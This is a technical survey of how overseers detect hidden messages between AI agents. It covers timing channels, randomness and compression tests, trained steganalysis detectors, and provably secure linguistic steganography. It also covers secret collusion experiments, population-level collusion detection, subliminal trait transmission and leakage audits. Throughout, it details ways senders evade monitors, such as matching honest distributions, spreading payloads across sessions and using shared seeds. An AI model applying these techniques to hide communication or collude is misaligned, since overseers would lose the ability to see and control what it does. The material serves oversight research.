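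With the threshold two standard deviations above the average for web traffic, the test caught every covert trace and flagged 7 percent of the innocent ones. It did much worse against UDP, a protocol whose traffic is already fairly regular because it sends packets as soon as they are ready. The test missed 63 percent of the UDP covert traces with the shortest interval. A sender could also hide by mixing in ordinary web traffic, which is less regular. When web traffic made up half of the packets in a trace, the test missed between 74 and 95 percent of the covert traces.

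In *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang estimated entropy directly and looked for values that were unusually high or low. They used two tests because a covert channel can disturb traffic in two ways.

Their first test checks how often each delay occurs. It divides the range of delays into 65,536 bins, sized so that honest traffic fills them evenly, and measures the entropy of the bin numbers. A channel that distorts the distribution fills the bins less evenly and lowers the entropy, but one that follows the typical distribution more consistently than honest traffic does can raise it. The second test uses only five bins and measures how hard it is to predict the next delay from the few before it. Honest web traffic scored 1.96 bits out of a possible 2.32. A much higher score means the usual connections between successive delays are missing,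 and a much lower one means the traffic is too predictable.

Gianvecchio and Wang set the thresholds to give a false alarm rate of about 1 percent and tested 100 samples of 2,000 packets from each of four channels.

| Channel | Caught by the first test | Caught by the second test |
|---|---|---|
| The packet-or-silence channel of Cabuk and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| Replays recorded honest delays in a new order | 2% | 100% |
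| Generates delays from a statistical model of honest traffic | 55% | 95% |
| Adds up to 20 milliseconds to the delays between keystrokes | 100% | 4% |

The replay channel uses real delays, so their frequencies are right and the first test did not detect it. But the payload determines their order, which disrupts the correlations between them, and the channel's score of 2.22 on the second test was too high. The model-based channel scored 1.16, which was too low. It refitted its model every 100 packets to follow changes in the traffic, which made bursts of short delays more predictable than real ones. The keystroke channel keeps the order of honest delays and shifts each only slightly, so only the test with fine bins detected it.

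The two tests together caught between 95 and 100 percent of each channel, but they needed a lot of traffic. The second test required about 700 delays to work reliably even on the simpler channels, and Gianvecchio and Wang found the keystroke channel difficult to detect with fewer than 1,600. A sender with a short message may finish before there are enough delays to detect it.

They also state that their principle, that a covert channel must change the entropy of the traffic, applies only to complex processes such as network traffic. If honest delays were independent of one another, shuffling them would destroy no correlations. They note that no efficient test could then detect the replay channel, provided the sender encrypted its payload first. Detection fails in the same way with independent status reports.

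### When honest traffic should be random

If the agents encrypt their honest messages or compress them almost perfectly, those messages should look like fair coin flips. The overseer can test this by trying to compress them. *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing* describes how to turn any lossless compressor into such a test. If a string of n bits compresses to L bits, the number of bits saved, n − L, measures the evidence that the string isn't random.

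The measure comes with a guarantee on false alarms. For any code that the receiver can decode without ambiguity, the quantities 2^(−L), added up over all possible strings, come to at most 1. This rule is the Kraft inequality. Each string of n fair coin flips has probability 2^(−n), so the average of 2^(n−L) is

Σ 2^(−n) × 2^(n−L) = Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 2^(−t) probability of reaching 2^t. So random data has at most a 2^(−t) probability of shrinking by t bits or more. An overseer that flags every message that shrinks by at least 20 bits will flag fewer than one random message in a million, with any compressor chosen in advance. *Safe Testing* (2019) points out that the number of bits saved is the logarithm of an E-variable, which is any measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong.

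According to *Safe Testing*, Ryabko and Monarev showed in 2005 that zip could substantially compress the output of standard random number generators. A compression test like this would also catch an agent that puts unencrypted English into a channel meant for ciphertext. But the test is guaranteed only to limit false alarms, not to detect hidden content, and compressing an encrypted payload saves no bits.

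The guarantee also depends on knowing the exact distribution of honest data. Unlike fair coin flips, honest English has no single, fully specified distribution. *Safe Testing* warns that the usual compression-based measures may lose the guarantee when innocent data could come from any of a range of distributions.

### Compressed or encrypted?

Real compressors produce output that is close to random but not fully random, so an overseer may hope to distinguish it from ciphertext. *Randomness Testing of Compressed Data* (2010) applied a test that counts zeros and ones, the simplest of 15 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for checking random number generators. The compressed versions of all eight files failed the test with every compressor in the study.

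Later tests use bytes instead of bits. A byte has 256 possible values, and in a random file each should appear about equally often. The chi-square test takes the difference between the actual and expected count for each value, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Random data scores about 255, with a standard deviation of 23. Compressed data often scores higher because some byte values remain slightly too common.

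In *HEDGE*, Casino, Choo and Patsakis (2019) combined two versions of this test with three NIST tests, which check for local imbalances between zeros and ones, a drift towards one of them, and short patterns that recur too often. Their program labels a fragment as encrypted only if it passes every test. They tested it on equal numbers of encrypted fragments and fragments from files compressed with zip, rar, bzip2 or gzip.

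| Fragment size | Overall accuracy | Compressed fragments mistaken for encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 69% | 56% |
| 4 KB | 82% | 30% |
| 16 KB | 90% | 14% |
| 64 KB | 95% | 4% |

At every size, about 6 to 7 percent of the encrypted fragments failed, because the thresholds exclude some truly random data by design. All the improvement comes from the compressed fragments, whose small irregularities become easier to detect with more data.

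The result also depends on what was in the file before compression. Casino and colleagues recognised every 64-kilobyte fragment of compressed text and programs. They had more trouble with MP3 and PDF files, which already contain compressed data. Compressing such a file again leaves little structure for the compressor to use or the test to detect.

EnCoD, the classifier that De Gaspari, Mancini and colleagues presented in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, gives a neural network the counts of all 256 byte values, whereas the chi-square test reduces them to one number. The network can learn that certain values are more common in a particular format. EnCoD can often identify the format too, with an overall accuracy of 83 percent on 2-kilobyte fragments. On the same data, HEDGE was about 10 percentage points less accurate than EnCoD at separating compressed from encrypted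 fragments. A majority vote among NIST's tests matched EnCoD's accuracy only when fragments reached 8 kilobytes.

Neither program decodes the compressed data. EnCoD ignores the order of the bytes, so shuffling a fragment's bytes would not change its classification. De Gaspari and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how accurate any classifier can be if it uses only the frequency of each byte value.

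Better compression removes most of the signal. De Gaspari and colleagues left one of their 16 data types, the output of xz, out of their overall accuracy figures because none of the methods could reliably tell it from ciphertext in small fragments. Classifiers trained specifically on xz were right about 50 percent of the time on fragments of up to 2 kilobytes, no better than chance, and about 70 percent of the time at 8 kilobytes. The researchers attribute this to how well xz compresses. *Randomness Testing of Compressed Data* found a similar trend, with the balance of zeros and ones seeming to approach that of random data as the compression ratio rose.

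The 70 percent result suggests that xz leaves a trace that is easier to detect in larger fragments. Relative entropy grows with the square of a small bias, so if the bias is halved, the overseer needs four times as much data for the same confidence. Agents usually send short messages, on which these tests work least well. They could also compress with a language model, which neither study tested but which should leave even smaller traces. They could remove nearly all traces by using a shared seed, as Chou and colleagues do.

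Casino and colleagues designed their program for single packets. De Gaspari and colleagues cut their test fragments from ordinary files to simulate damaged disks or partial traffic, where the header that identifies the format is often missing. An overseer of agents normally has the whole message and can try to decompress it. If a supposed gzip file doesn't decompress, the overseer can tell something is wrong without a classifier.

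A file can decompress successfully, or be classified as "compressed", and still carry a payload. If an agent hides a payload in the wording of a report and then compresses the report with gzip, the result is ordinary gzip output. Classifiers that distinguish compressed from encrypted data can detect ciphertext sent in place of a compressed file, but they give no information about payloads added before compression.

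### Why no test can certify randomness

Shortening a message with a compressor proves that the message had structure, but failing to shorten it shows only that this compressor found none. A better compressor might succeed. The overseer would ideally use the best possible compressor, which would find the message's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

No program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few extra instructions, it could go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity of more than a million bits, and print it. But then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

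Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument in the 1970s to show that proof doesn't help either. Given any consistent set of axioms, a program can check every possible proof until it finds one that some string has a complexity above a certain limit, then print that string. If the limit is much larger than the program, the program would print a string proved to need a longer one. This is the same contradiction, so no such proof can exist. Every such set of axioms therefore has a limit beyond which it can't prove that any particular string is that complex.

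Yet almost all strings are incompressible or nearly so, because there are too few short programs to describe them. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. An overseer that picks a million-bit string at random can be almost certain that the string is incompressible, but it can never prove this.

Chaitin's theorem limits certainty about a single string, but cryptography also prevents an overseer from getting the strong statistical evidence that might otherwise be enough. Suppose an agent encrypts a gigabyte of zeros with a 256-bit key. The key, the encryption program and the number of zeros fully describe the ciphertext, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But a compressor that found any of this structure in a feasible time would distinguish the ciphertext from random bits, which a secure cipher is supposed to prevent.

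If one-way functions exist, then some ciphers produce output that no efficient test can distinguish from random data, whether the test is a compressor, a statistical randomness test or a neural network that nobody has trained yet. A better general-purpose test can't overcome this limit, but an overseer may still find the key on one of the machines running the agents.

Even if an overseer were certain that a message was truly random, it would not know whether the message carried hidden content. Under a one-time pad, every ciphertext has the same distribution as fair coin flips, whatever the payload. An agent may also have an ordinary reason to send random bits, such as giving another program a fresh key. The result of Ryabko and Ryabko on highly irregular sources does not help the overseer here, because random bits are the easiest source for a sender to imitate.

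### Ten messages in a million

Even when honest messages have structure, a good test can be hard to use. In the earlier example, a system carries a million messages a day, ten of them with payloads. A test that detects 95 percent of payloads and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent would catch nine or ten payloads on an average day and again raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be correct. If an investigator needed five minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms would take more than 800 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 while detection stayed at 95 percent.

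HEDGE falls far short of this. If all the innocent messages were compressed and 64 kilobytes long, it would mistake about 42,000 of them for ciphertext every day. If they were one kilobyte long, it would mistake about 560,000. De Gaspari and colleagues advise against basing automatic decisions, such as blocking traffic, on any one method of this kind alone, and recommend using their classifiers as one signal among several.

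Most experiments are also too small to show that a detector's false alarm rate is as low as the overseer needs. Nechta's detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 ordinary texts, but a detector with a true rate of 3 in 10,000 would also raise none in about one of every twenty such tests. That rate would produce 300 false alarms a day on this system. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 105,000 would require testing about 315,000 innocent messages without a single false alarm. The 100 samples per channel that Gianvecchio and Wang used are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent with any confidence.

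The overseer could run a second test on the messages the first one flags. If that test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, nine real payloads and about 100 false alarms remain. But errors are rarely independent when both tests measure similar things. If the chi-square test classifies an MP3 file as random, a neural network that counts the same bytes probably will too.

Grouping alarms by sender may help more. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 1,000 messages a day, and all ten payloads come from one of them. An honest agent triggers about 10 alarms a day by chance, while the sender of the payloads triggers about 19. If the overseer investigates only agents with 19 or more alarms, it investigates about seven honest agents a day and catches the sender on roughly six days out of ten. After a week of similar traffic, the difference is usually obvious. But if ten agents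 send one payload each, each triggers only about one extra alarm, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation.

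## How well do detectors work on messages written by language models?

An overseer who can read the text can also train a neural network on labeled honest texts and stegotexts to tell them apart. Unlike byte counts and compressed lengths, this method takes into account what a message says. Researchers usually start with BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), language models designed to analyze text rather than generate it, and fine-tune them on a few thousand examples.

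These detectors can work when the hiding method distorts the text, but they do about as well as random guessing on text from methods with a security proof.

### Trained detectors against provably secure methods

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* reports tests of two such methods on text from three language models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b. For each model, the experimenters generated 5,000 pairs of texts that continued the opening words of web pages. Each pair had one honest text and one of the same length with a payload. Three detectors, one built on BERT and two on RoBERTa, were trained on 60 percent of the texts and tested on another 20 percent. Their 18 accuracies ranged from 47.6 to 52.6 percent. With about 1,000 test texts, guessing would typically score within 1.6 points of 50 percent and quite often further away, so neither the highest nor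 the lowest accuracy is good evidence of a difference from chance. Three human judges, given a mixture of honest texts and texts that used the paper's own method, were right between 46.6 and 50.6 percent of the time.

In *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, Pang and Bai (2025) tested six secure methods on three newer models of about 7 billion parameters each. The models answered questions in one dataset and wrote Chinese social media posts in the other. For each combination of method, model and dataset, Pang and Bai trained a BERT-based detector on 1,000 stegotexts and matching honest texts. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 49.7 to 55.2 percent.

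F1 is a poor guide here. It combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are stegotexts) with recall (the share of stegotexts that the detector flags). When half of the texts are stegotexts, a detector that flags everything scores 67 percent, and one that flags 61 percent of texts at random scores 55 percent. The best result in the study is therefore no better than guessing could achieve.

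The scores still show a faint pattern. Nearly all the highest ones belong to two methods, Meteor and the coupling method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, while the other four methods never exceed 52 percent. Meteor is known to distort the model's probabilities slightly. The coupling method should not, but its texts differed from ordinary samples in other ways in this test. With one model, 69 percent of their pairs of neighbouring tokens were distinct, compared with 61 percent in ordinary text. Pang and Bai had to rewrite the program for larger models, which may have introduced an error. The difference would also appear if the coupling method's texts were shorter, because shorter texts contain less repetition.

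At 52.6 percent accuracy, a detector's false alarm and miss rates add up to about 95 percent, which is far too high for an overseer monitoring a busy channel where few messages carry payloads.

Better detectors may exist, or be easy to build. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020, and only five of the 60 can use a large language model. A stronger detector could well find more hidden content in the output of an imperfect method, but it would not help against a method that reproduces the honest distribution exactly, because Cachin's bound holds for every test.

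### What older methods give away

Many older methods change an existing text, for example by swapping synonyms. Others let a language model write the text but choose tokens with probabilities that differ from the model's. A Huffman code represents each possible next token with a whole number of bits, so it can only produce probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose a model gives "coli" a 97 percent probability after "E.". Honest text then continues in some other way 3 times in 100, but text written with the Huffman code does so half the time, which makes an unexpected word there about 17 times as likely.

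Pang and Bai write that well-designed classifiers have a noticeable advantage against methods that distort the distribution like this. They don't quantify this advantage, but the range-coding paper reports how far several methods depart from the model's own probabilities. The table uses its figures for GPT-2. The last column shows how much text is needed for the total relative entropy to reach 10 bits, where both error rates fell to about 3 percent in the biased-compressor example.

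| Method | Relative entropy per token, in bits | Tokens needed to reach 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.042 | 240 |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 | 5,100 |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping | 0.00016 | 62,000 |
| Simple range coding | 0.000000000000017 | 600 trillion |
| Methods that keep the probabilities exact | 0 | never |

Most of these distortions come from rounding. In simple range coding, the payload is a whole number, and each possible next token gets a share of the possible numbers in proportion to its probability. A 16-bit payload has 65,536 possible numbers, so a token with a probability of 65 percent should get 42,598.4 of them but gets 42,599. Longer payloads make the error smaller, which is why the figure in the table is so small. Programs based on arithmetic coding round much more coarsely whenever their interval becomes narrow, and these errors add up.

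By this measure, Meteor should be easy to catch within a page of text. Yet Pang and Bai's detector never scored above 54.2 percent on Meteor, even with messages of up to 500 tokens. The distortion is smaller on some models, and on Llama-2 it would take about 800 tokens to reach 10 bits. The detector was also given only the text. The best possible test runs the sender's model on the same prompt and compares how likely each token is under ordinary sampling and under the hiding method. A classifier built on BERT can only estimate those probabilities from the text. The owner of a multi-agent system often has the model and the prompts, and should then be able to catch imperfect methods that a text classifier misses.

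### Secure compared with what?

The proofs for these methods compare stegotext with the output of the model that wrote it. They don't show that this output looks like the messages an overseer expects. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* expresses this as an inequality:

d(T, S) ≤ d(T, M) + d(M, S)

Here T is the true distribution of messages in the channel, M is the model's output and S is the stegotext. The distance d is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, which equals the best advantage any test can have in telling them apart. A security proof shows that the last term is zero, or too small for any feasible test to exploit. The proof doesn't affect d(T, M), which depends on how good the language model is. If the channel normally carries letters written by people, prose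 from GPT-2 will stand out whether or not it hides anything. Yan and colleagues count this among the field's unrealistic security evaluations.

Honest messages between AI agents also come from a language model, so d(T, M) can be zero as well, but only if the sender uses the same model, prompt and settings that produce the honest messages. Many developers restrict a model to the more likely tokens at each step, to avoid odd wording. Suppose the excluded tokens have a combined probability of 3 percent at each step, and a sender hides its payload in text sampled from the full vocabulary, as the range-coding experiments did. In a message of 200 tokens, the chance that no excluded token appears is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. An overseer who runs the model can flag any message that contains one, and will catch 99.8 percent of the stegotexts with no false alarms. This is consistent with the security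 proof, because the sender matched the full-vocabulary distribution perfectly, while honest messages follow the restricted one.

*Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch by defining the target as the distribution that remains after such restrictions. The sender still has to know which restrictions honest agents use. Two copies of the same agent would know this, but an agent writing to another company's system might not.

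### From the proof to a working program

Implementations also differ from what the proofs assume in ways unrelated to the choice of model. Some of these differences help the overseer, while others only cause problems for the receiver.

Ambiguous tokenisation is mostly a problem for the receiver. A model may write "anything" as two tokens, "any" and "thing", but the receiver's program may read the finished word as one token. From that point on, the program computes different probabilities and decodes the wrong bits. In tests by Qi and colleagues, this corrupted 1.7 to 6.3 percent of the hidden bits, depending on the language and the number of candidate tokens. Because one misreading disturbs everything after it, an error-correcting code alone does not solve the problem. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language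 Models*, found that such mismatches were infrequent and temporary across several models.

The sender's attempts to repair the problem can help the overseer. An early repair removes every candidate token that forms the beginning of another candidate. If such tokens make up one in ten tokens of honest text, the probability that an honest text of 100 tokens contains none of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. An overseer with the model could catch all of these stegotexts by flagging every text that contains no such tokens. Qi and colleagues found that, with 256 candidates, the repair also raised the text's perplexity from 4.6 to 63.7. Perplexity is a model's average uncertainty per token, expressed as a number of equally likely choices. A gentler repair, which removes as little probability as possible, instead made the text more predictable than normal.

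Qi and colleagues' repair keeps the probabilities exact but reduces how much the sender can hide. In English with 256 candidates, the payload fell from 1.81 to 0.39 bits per token, and according to Yan and colleagues it falls to zero when the method has to work with the entire vocabulary. The smaller payload doesn't help an overseer detect the hidden content. Agents that exchange token numbers instead of text avoid the problem entirely. Qi and colleagues consider exchanging token numbers highly suspicious on a public channel, but it might be routine between two programs.

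The point where a text ends can also reveal that it carries a payload. Yan and colleagues note that current programs usually stop as soon as the payload is complete, which leaves text that breaks off unnaturally. An overseer could measure this weakness in the range-coding method, which stops roughly when the total information in its tokens (the sum of −log₂ p) reaches the length of the payload. If every payload has 128 bits, every stegotext ends near 128 bits, while honest texts end when the writer has finished. According to the range-coding paper's proof, an efficient test cannot compute the probability of stopping without details of the model, but by Kerckhoffs's principle, the overseer has those details. The trained detectors had little chance of detecting this trace, since they didn't run the model and each honest text had the same length as its partner. Pang and Bai designed their method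 to continue until the text ends naturally, so it should not leave this trace.

Hidden messages are also less reliable when two agents depend on a large model that runs on a commercial provider's servers. Yan and colleagues report that the same model can return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. If the receiver cannot reproduce the sender's probabilities, it may fail to recover the payload. Pang and Bai advise readers to run their own model for this reason. These failures do not help an overseer detect hidden content in the text.

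### From improvised codes to undetectable channels

All of these tests used programs that researchers had written. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) were early to study how much a language model could do by itself. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, they tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the separate skills that hidden communication requires.

GPT-4 was the best of the models tested but was still quite poor at most of these skills. Without discussion, two copies of it settled on the same simple encoding 56 percent of the time and the same complex one 16 percent of the time. It handled a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, correctly only 54 percent of the time. It could not encrypt anything with a secret key unless it had a tool for running code, and it could produce minimum-entropy couplings only for the smallest tables. When two copies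 had to coordinate in front of an overseer, they succeeded without detection about 26 percent of the time.

Motwani and colleagues concluded that models of that generation lacked advanced hiding skills, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures were probably enough to contain the risk. They also saw these skills improving quickly with each generation, and warned that colluding models might gain an advantage even over an equally capable overseer. Two years later, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents with realistic access to tools can already set up undetectable channels. An overseer can therefore no longer assume that agents are limited to clumsy codes they invent themselves.

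### Watching a population of agents

Detectors can also examine what agents do, since a single message may reveal nothing. Pang and Bai point out that their proof covers the distribution of messages and not the behaviour of users or networks, so defences based on behaviour still apply. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a behaviour-based detector for agents that belong to different organisations and share infrastructure.

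One of his examples is a procurement auction in which competing suppliers send agents to bid. If a few agents secretly arrange who wins each round, each bid can still look reasonable on its own. The agents typically need to exchange only one to three bits per round. The overseer sees messages, timing and tool calls (an agent's requests to run a program or look something up), possibly for only some of the agents. It has no access to other organisations' models or private prompts.

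The detector pools five signals. The most important is mutual information, which here measures how much an agent's messages reveal about the outcome over many runs. This can expose agents that signal by choosing among true statements, even though their wording may be normal. For the second signal, the detector shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real assignment stands out from the shuffled ones. The other three are unusual word patterns, unusual timing and unusual sequences of tool calls. A classifier combines all five into one score, so the detector may still detect a group from its timing when the group keeps its wording inconspicuous.

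To limit false alarms, the overseer first scores honest runs, in which no agents collude, then sets the threshold so that only 1 percent or 0.1 percent of them score above it. The 0.1 percent limit requires at least 999 honest runs. It holds only if later honest runs resemble the ones already scored, which becomes doubtful whenever an organisation updates its agents.

Ghanem sets targets for the detector's false alarms but has not measured how many colluding groups it would catch. He states that all the figures in his results tables are illustrative placeholders. Unlike many tests, his planned experiment has the colluding agents revise their code after each round to lower the detector's score, so the result would show how quickly detection gets worse as they adapt.

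Ghanem also gives a theoretical limit. At a false alarm rate of α,

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

where ε is the relative entropy between honest and collusive traces, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε is 0.005 nats, no test can catch more than 6 percent of the colluding groups with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. An overseer that sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages has at most a quarter of the relative entropy to work with, under the assumption that each message contributes independently. This halves the limit on its advantage over guessing.

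The formula puts a higher limit on the overseer's detection rate than Cachin's bound does. With ε at 0.01 bits and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the limit is 6.9 percent instead of 2.7 percent.

Ghanem infers that detection is hopeless below some threshold rate of hidden communication and feasible above it. But the linear and square-root rules for hidden capacity suggest that no single threshold exists, because the rate at which agents can communicate undetected depends on how closely they imitate honest behaviour and how much evidence the overseer pools. Ghanem also describes how agents could spread a payload over several sessions to exploit an overseer that tests each session separately. He suggests linking each agent's records across sessions, which requires identities that agents cannot simply discard.

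### When nobody intends to hide anything

Data can also carry something unwanted that no sender planned. Cloud and colleagues, who published their experiments in *Nature* in 2026, call this effect subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They used a filter to keep only answers made up of a few whole numbers below 1,000 in a plain format, with no words. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of these exchanges. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

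Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that earlier training had made malicious, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers hardly ever did. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data, but the models could not do so reliably.

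The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let the teacher's special training shift them by a small amount v. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jv, where J describes how strongly each parameter affects the output. If the student takes a small training step to imitate the teacher, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJv. The component of this movement along v is proportional to

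vᵀJᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along v, whatever the input is about. The argument no longer works for a student with different starting parameters, because its J is different.

A filter has nothing to flag in near-random data such as these lists of numbers, because each list looks arbitrary and is harmless. Together, the lists differ slightly from what the base model would have written without the trait, and that difference is enough to transmit the trait. Lossless compression wouldn't remove the difference, because the receiver gets exactly the same numbers back. Truly random numbers, chosen without any influence from the teacher, could not transmit a trait.

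Subliminal learning differs from one agent reading another's message. The teacher and student share no key or agreed code, and the teacher can't choose an arbitrary payload such as a password or a time to act. Most importantly, the student has to train on the data, which changes its parameters. When Cloud and colleagues put the examples into a model's prompt instead, the model did not pick up the trait. An agent that only reads a list of numbers from another agent should therefore be safe from this effect. But if the developer stores the agents' traffic and later uses it to train the same base model, a trait can spread even if a filter approved every message.

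## What can an audit of messages and their effects certify?

An overseer whose detectors find nothing may want to certify the channel, reasoning that if the messages follow exactly the distribution honest agents produce and the agents do their job properly, nothing private is getting out. Pandey and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this inference is valid, which rarely hold.

The motivating case is a personal assistant that runs on a user's device and can read the user's emails and health records. The assistant hands routine work to a cloud agent that does not need to know what the records contain. An overseer at the edge of the device reads everything the assistant sends out. The hidden payload here is a private fact, such as whether a record contains a certain diagnosis.

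### Why the leakage is an interval

Pandey and colleagues give this overseer far more knowledge than a real one would have. It knows how common each private fact is, how an honest assistant would write, how the cloud agent reacts to any message and which attacks to suspect. It also knows the exact distribution of the messages the actual assistant sends, as if it had observed an unlimited number of them. The only thing it isn't told is which private facts lay behind which message. To learn that, it would have to see the records that the arrangement is meant to keep private.

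Leakage is the mutual information between the private facts and the message, or the average number of bits the message reveals about them. Suppose a private fact is true half the time, and the assistant writes "nearly" in three quarters of its reports and "almost" in the rest. If it picks the word without regard to the fact, the leakage is zero. If it instead writes "almost" in half of the reports where the fact is true and never where it is false, "almost" still appears in a quarter of all reports, but the leakage is 0.311 bits. Mixing the two rules can produce any value in between. The overseer sees the same word frequencies in every case, so it can conclude only that the leakage is from 0 to 0.311 bits.

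The upper end of the interval is 0.311 bits, the same as for an encrypted bit hidden in this choice of words. In general, a minimum-entropy coupling sets the upper end, with the private facts in place of the ciphertext. More data doesn't narrow the interval, because the overseer already knows the distribution of messages exactly. The interval shrinks to a single point only if either the private facts or the message is constant.

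Watching what the cloud agent does with the messages doesn't help either. If the receiver is fixed, the probability of seeing message z followed by action a is

P(z, a) = P(z) × P(a | z)

The overseer gets the first factor from the traffic and the second from what it knows about the receiver. Neither depends on which facts the sender paired with which message, so a leaking assistant and an honest one produce the same record of messages and actions.

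The interval can grow faster than the number of rounds. Pandey and colleagues calculate this for a fair private bit and two messages with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. One round allows up to 0.459 bits of leakage. Two independent rounds allow 1.099 bits, or 1.394 if the sender knows both private bits in advance, because it can match pairs of messages to pairs of bits more closely than single messages to single bits. To avoid detection, the sender must reproduce the distribution of the whole transcript. If honest agents send two independent fair bits and a leaking agent always sends the same bit twice, each round looks normal by itself, but an overseer that compares the two rounds will soon notice.

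### The condition for certainty

A useful message has to reveal something, so Pandey and colleagues divide what the sender knows into the facts the task needs, R, and the remaining private facts, N. They then strengthen the audit by also telling the overseer how messages are distributed for each value of R. If the real sender's distribution matches the honest sender's for every value of R, the receiver performs exactly as well as it would with the honest sender on any measure that depends only on R and the receiver's actions.

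The total leakage is then I(R; Z), the part of the message Z that the task requires, plus an unknown amount between zero and some maximum. This maximum is zero, and the audit is certain, only if in every task state either the remaining private facts or the honest message is fully determined.

The status reports can meet the condition in two ways. The first is that every state of the machine, such as a nearly full disk, permits exactly one report, so the state determines the honest message. The second is that the agent knows nothing beyond the state of the machine, so it has nothing else to leak. But if even one state permits two wordings, and the agent knows a private fact that could be true or false in that state, the audit can no longer determine the leakage.

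Pandey and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent reads an incident record and must send the incident to one of 16 teams, all equally likely. The record also contains a private bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's message consists of the correct team and one extra bit. An honest agent tosses a coin for the extra bit, and a leaking agent copies the private bit into it.

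| | Honest agent | Leaking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents routed correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Probability that the extra bit is 1, for any route | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Information about the record in each message | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| How often the extra bit equals the private bit | 50% | 100% |

The route accounts for log₂ 16 = 4 bits in both columns, and the fifth bit is the leak. The first two rows hold everything the overseer can measure, and they are the same in both columns. Knowing the true route of every incident wouldn't help the overseer, because both agents report it correctly. If the receiver acts on the extra bit, for instance by copying it into its output, that output will still equal 1 half of the time in both cases.

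If the overseer learns the private bit, it can tell the agents apart quickly. Starting from even odds, it can judge correctly three times out of four after a single message. An honest agent's extra bit would match the private bit in ten straight messages only once in 1,024 runs.

### A private bit in 8,192 messages

Honest agents don't usually append coin tosses to their messages, but they can choose their wording freely. Pandey and colleagues tested how well that choice serves the same purpose, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, and 64 invented incident records. Each record had one of four fault types and one of four severity levels, which together determined one of 16 routes. It also had administrative details that determined the private bit. The model wrote a three-line message with the fault, the severity and a short summary, under instructions not to mention the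 administrative details. A simple program then chose the route from the first two lines.

The leaking sender used the same model and instructions as the honest sender. For each incident, it chose from up to 16 honest messages and sent one whose fingerprint, a single bit computed from the exact text, matched the private bit. It therefore sent only messages that the honest model had written. This method is close to the one-bit scheme of Hopper and colleagues, but it doesn't use a key.

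In 8,192 test rounds, the fingerprint of the leaking sender's message matched the private bit every time, compared with 49.9 percent for honest messages. The leaking sender's messages led to the correct route in 98.60 percent of rounds and the honest sender's in 98.90 percent. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.65 percentage points to a gain of 0.04, so the leak may not have affected accuracy.

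Pandey and colleagues measured their monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen leaking message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Monitors based on message format, short strings of characters or how unlikely the text was under the model scored between 0.490 and 0.504. A monitor given information about how the sender selected its messages scored 0.645 on a single message and 0.972 when it pooled 16 messages.

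A monitor can succeed even though an honest model wrote every word, because that model didn't fully obey its instructions and stated at least one administrative detail in 18.8 percent of its messages. Suppose a message mentions a detail that reveals a private bit of 1. In honest traffic, its fingerprint is 1 half the time. The leaking sender almost never sends such a message with a fingerprint of 0, and sends it with a fingerprint of 1 almost twice as often as an honest sender would. The informed monitor looks for this agreement between the revealed bit and the fingerprint. A message that reveals nothing about the private bit is equally likely from either sender, so it provides no evidence.

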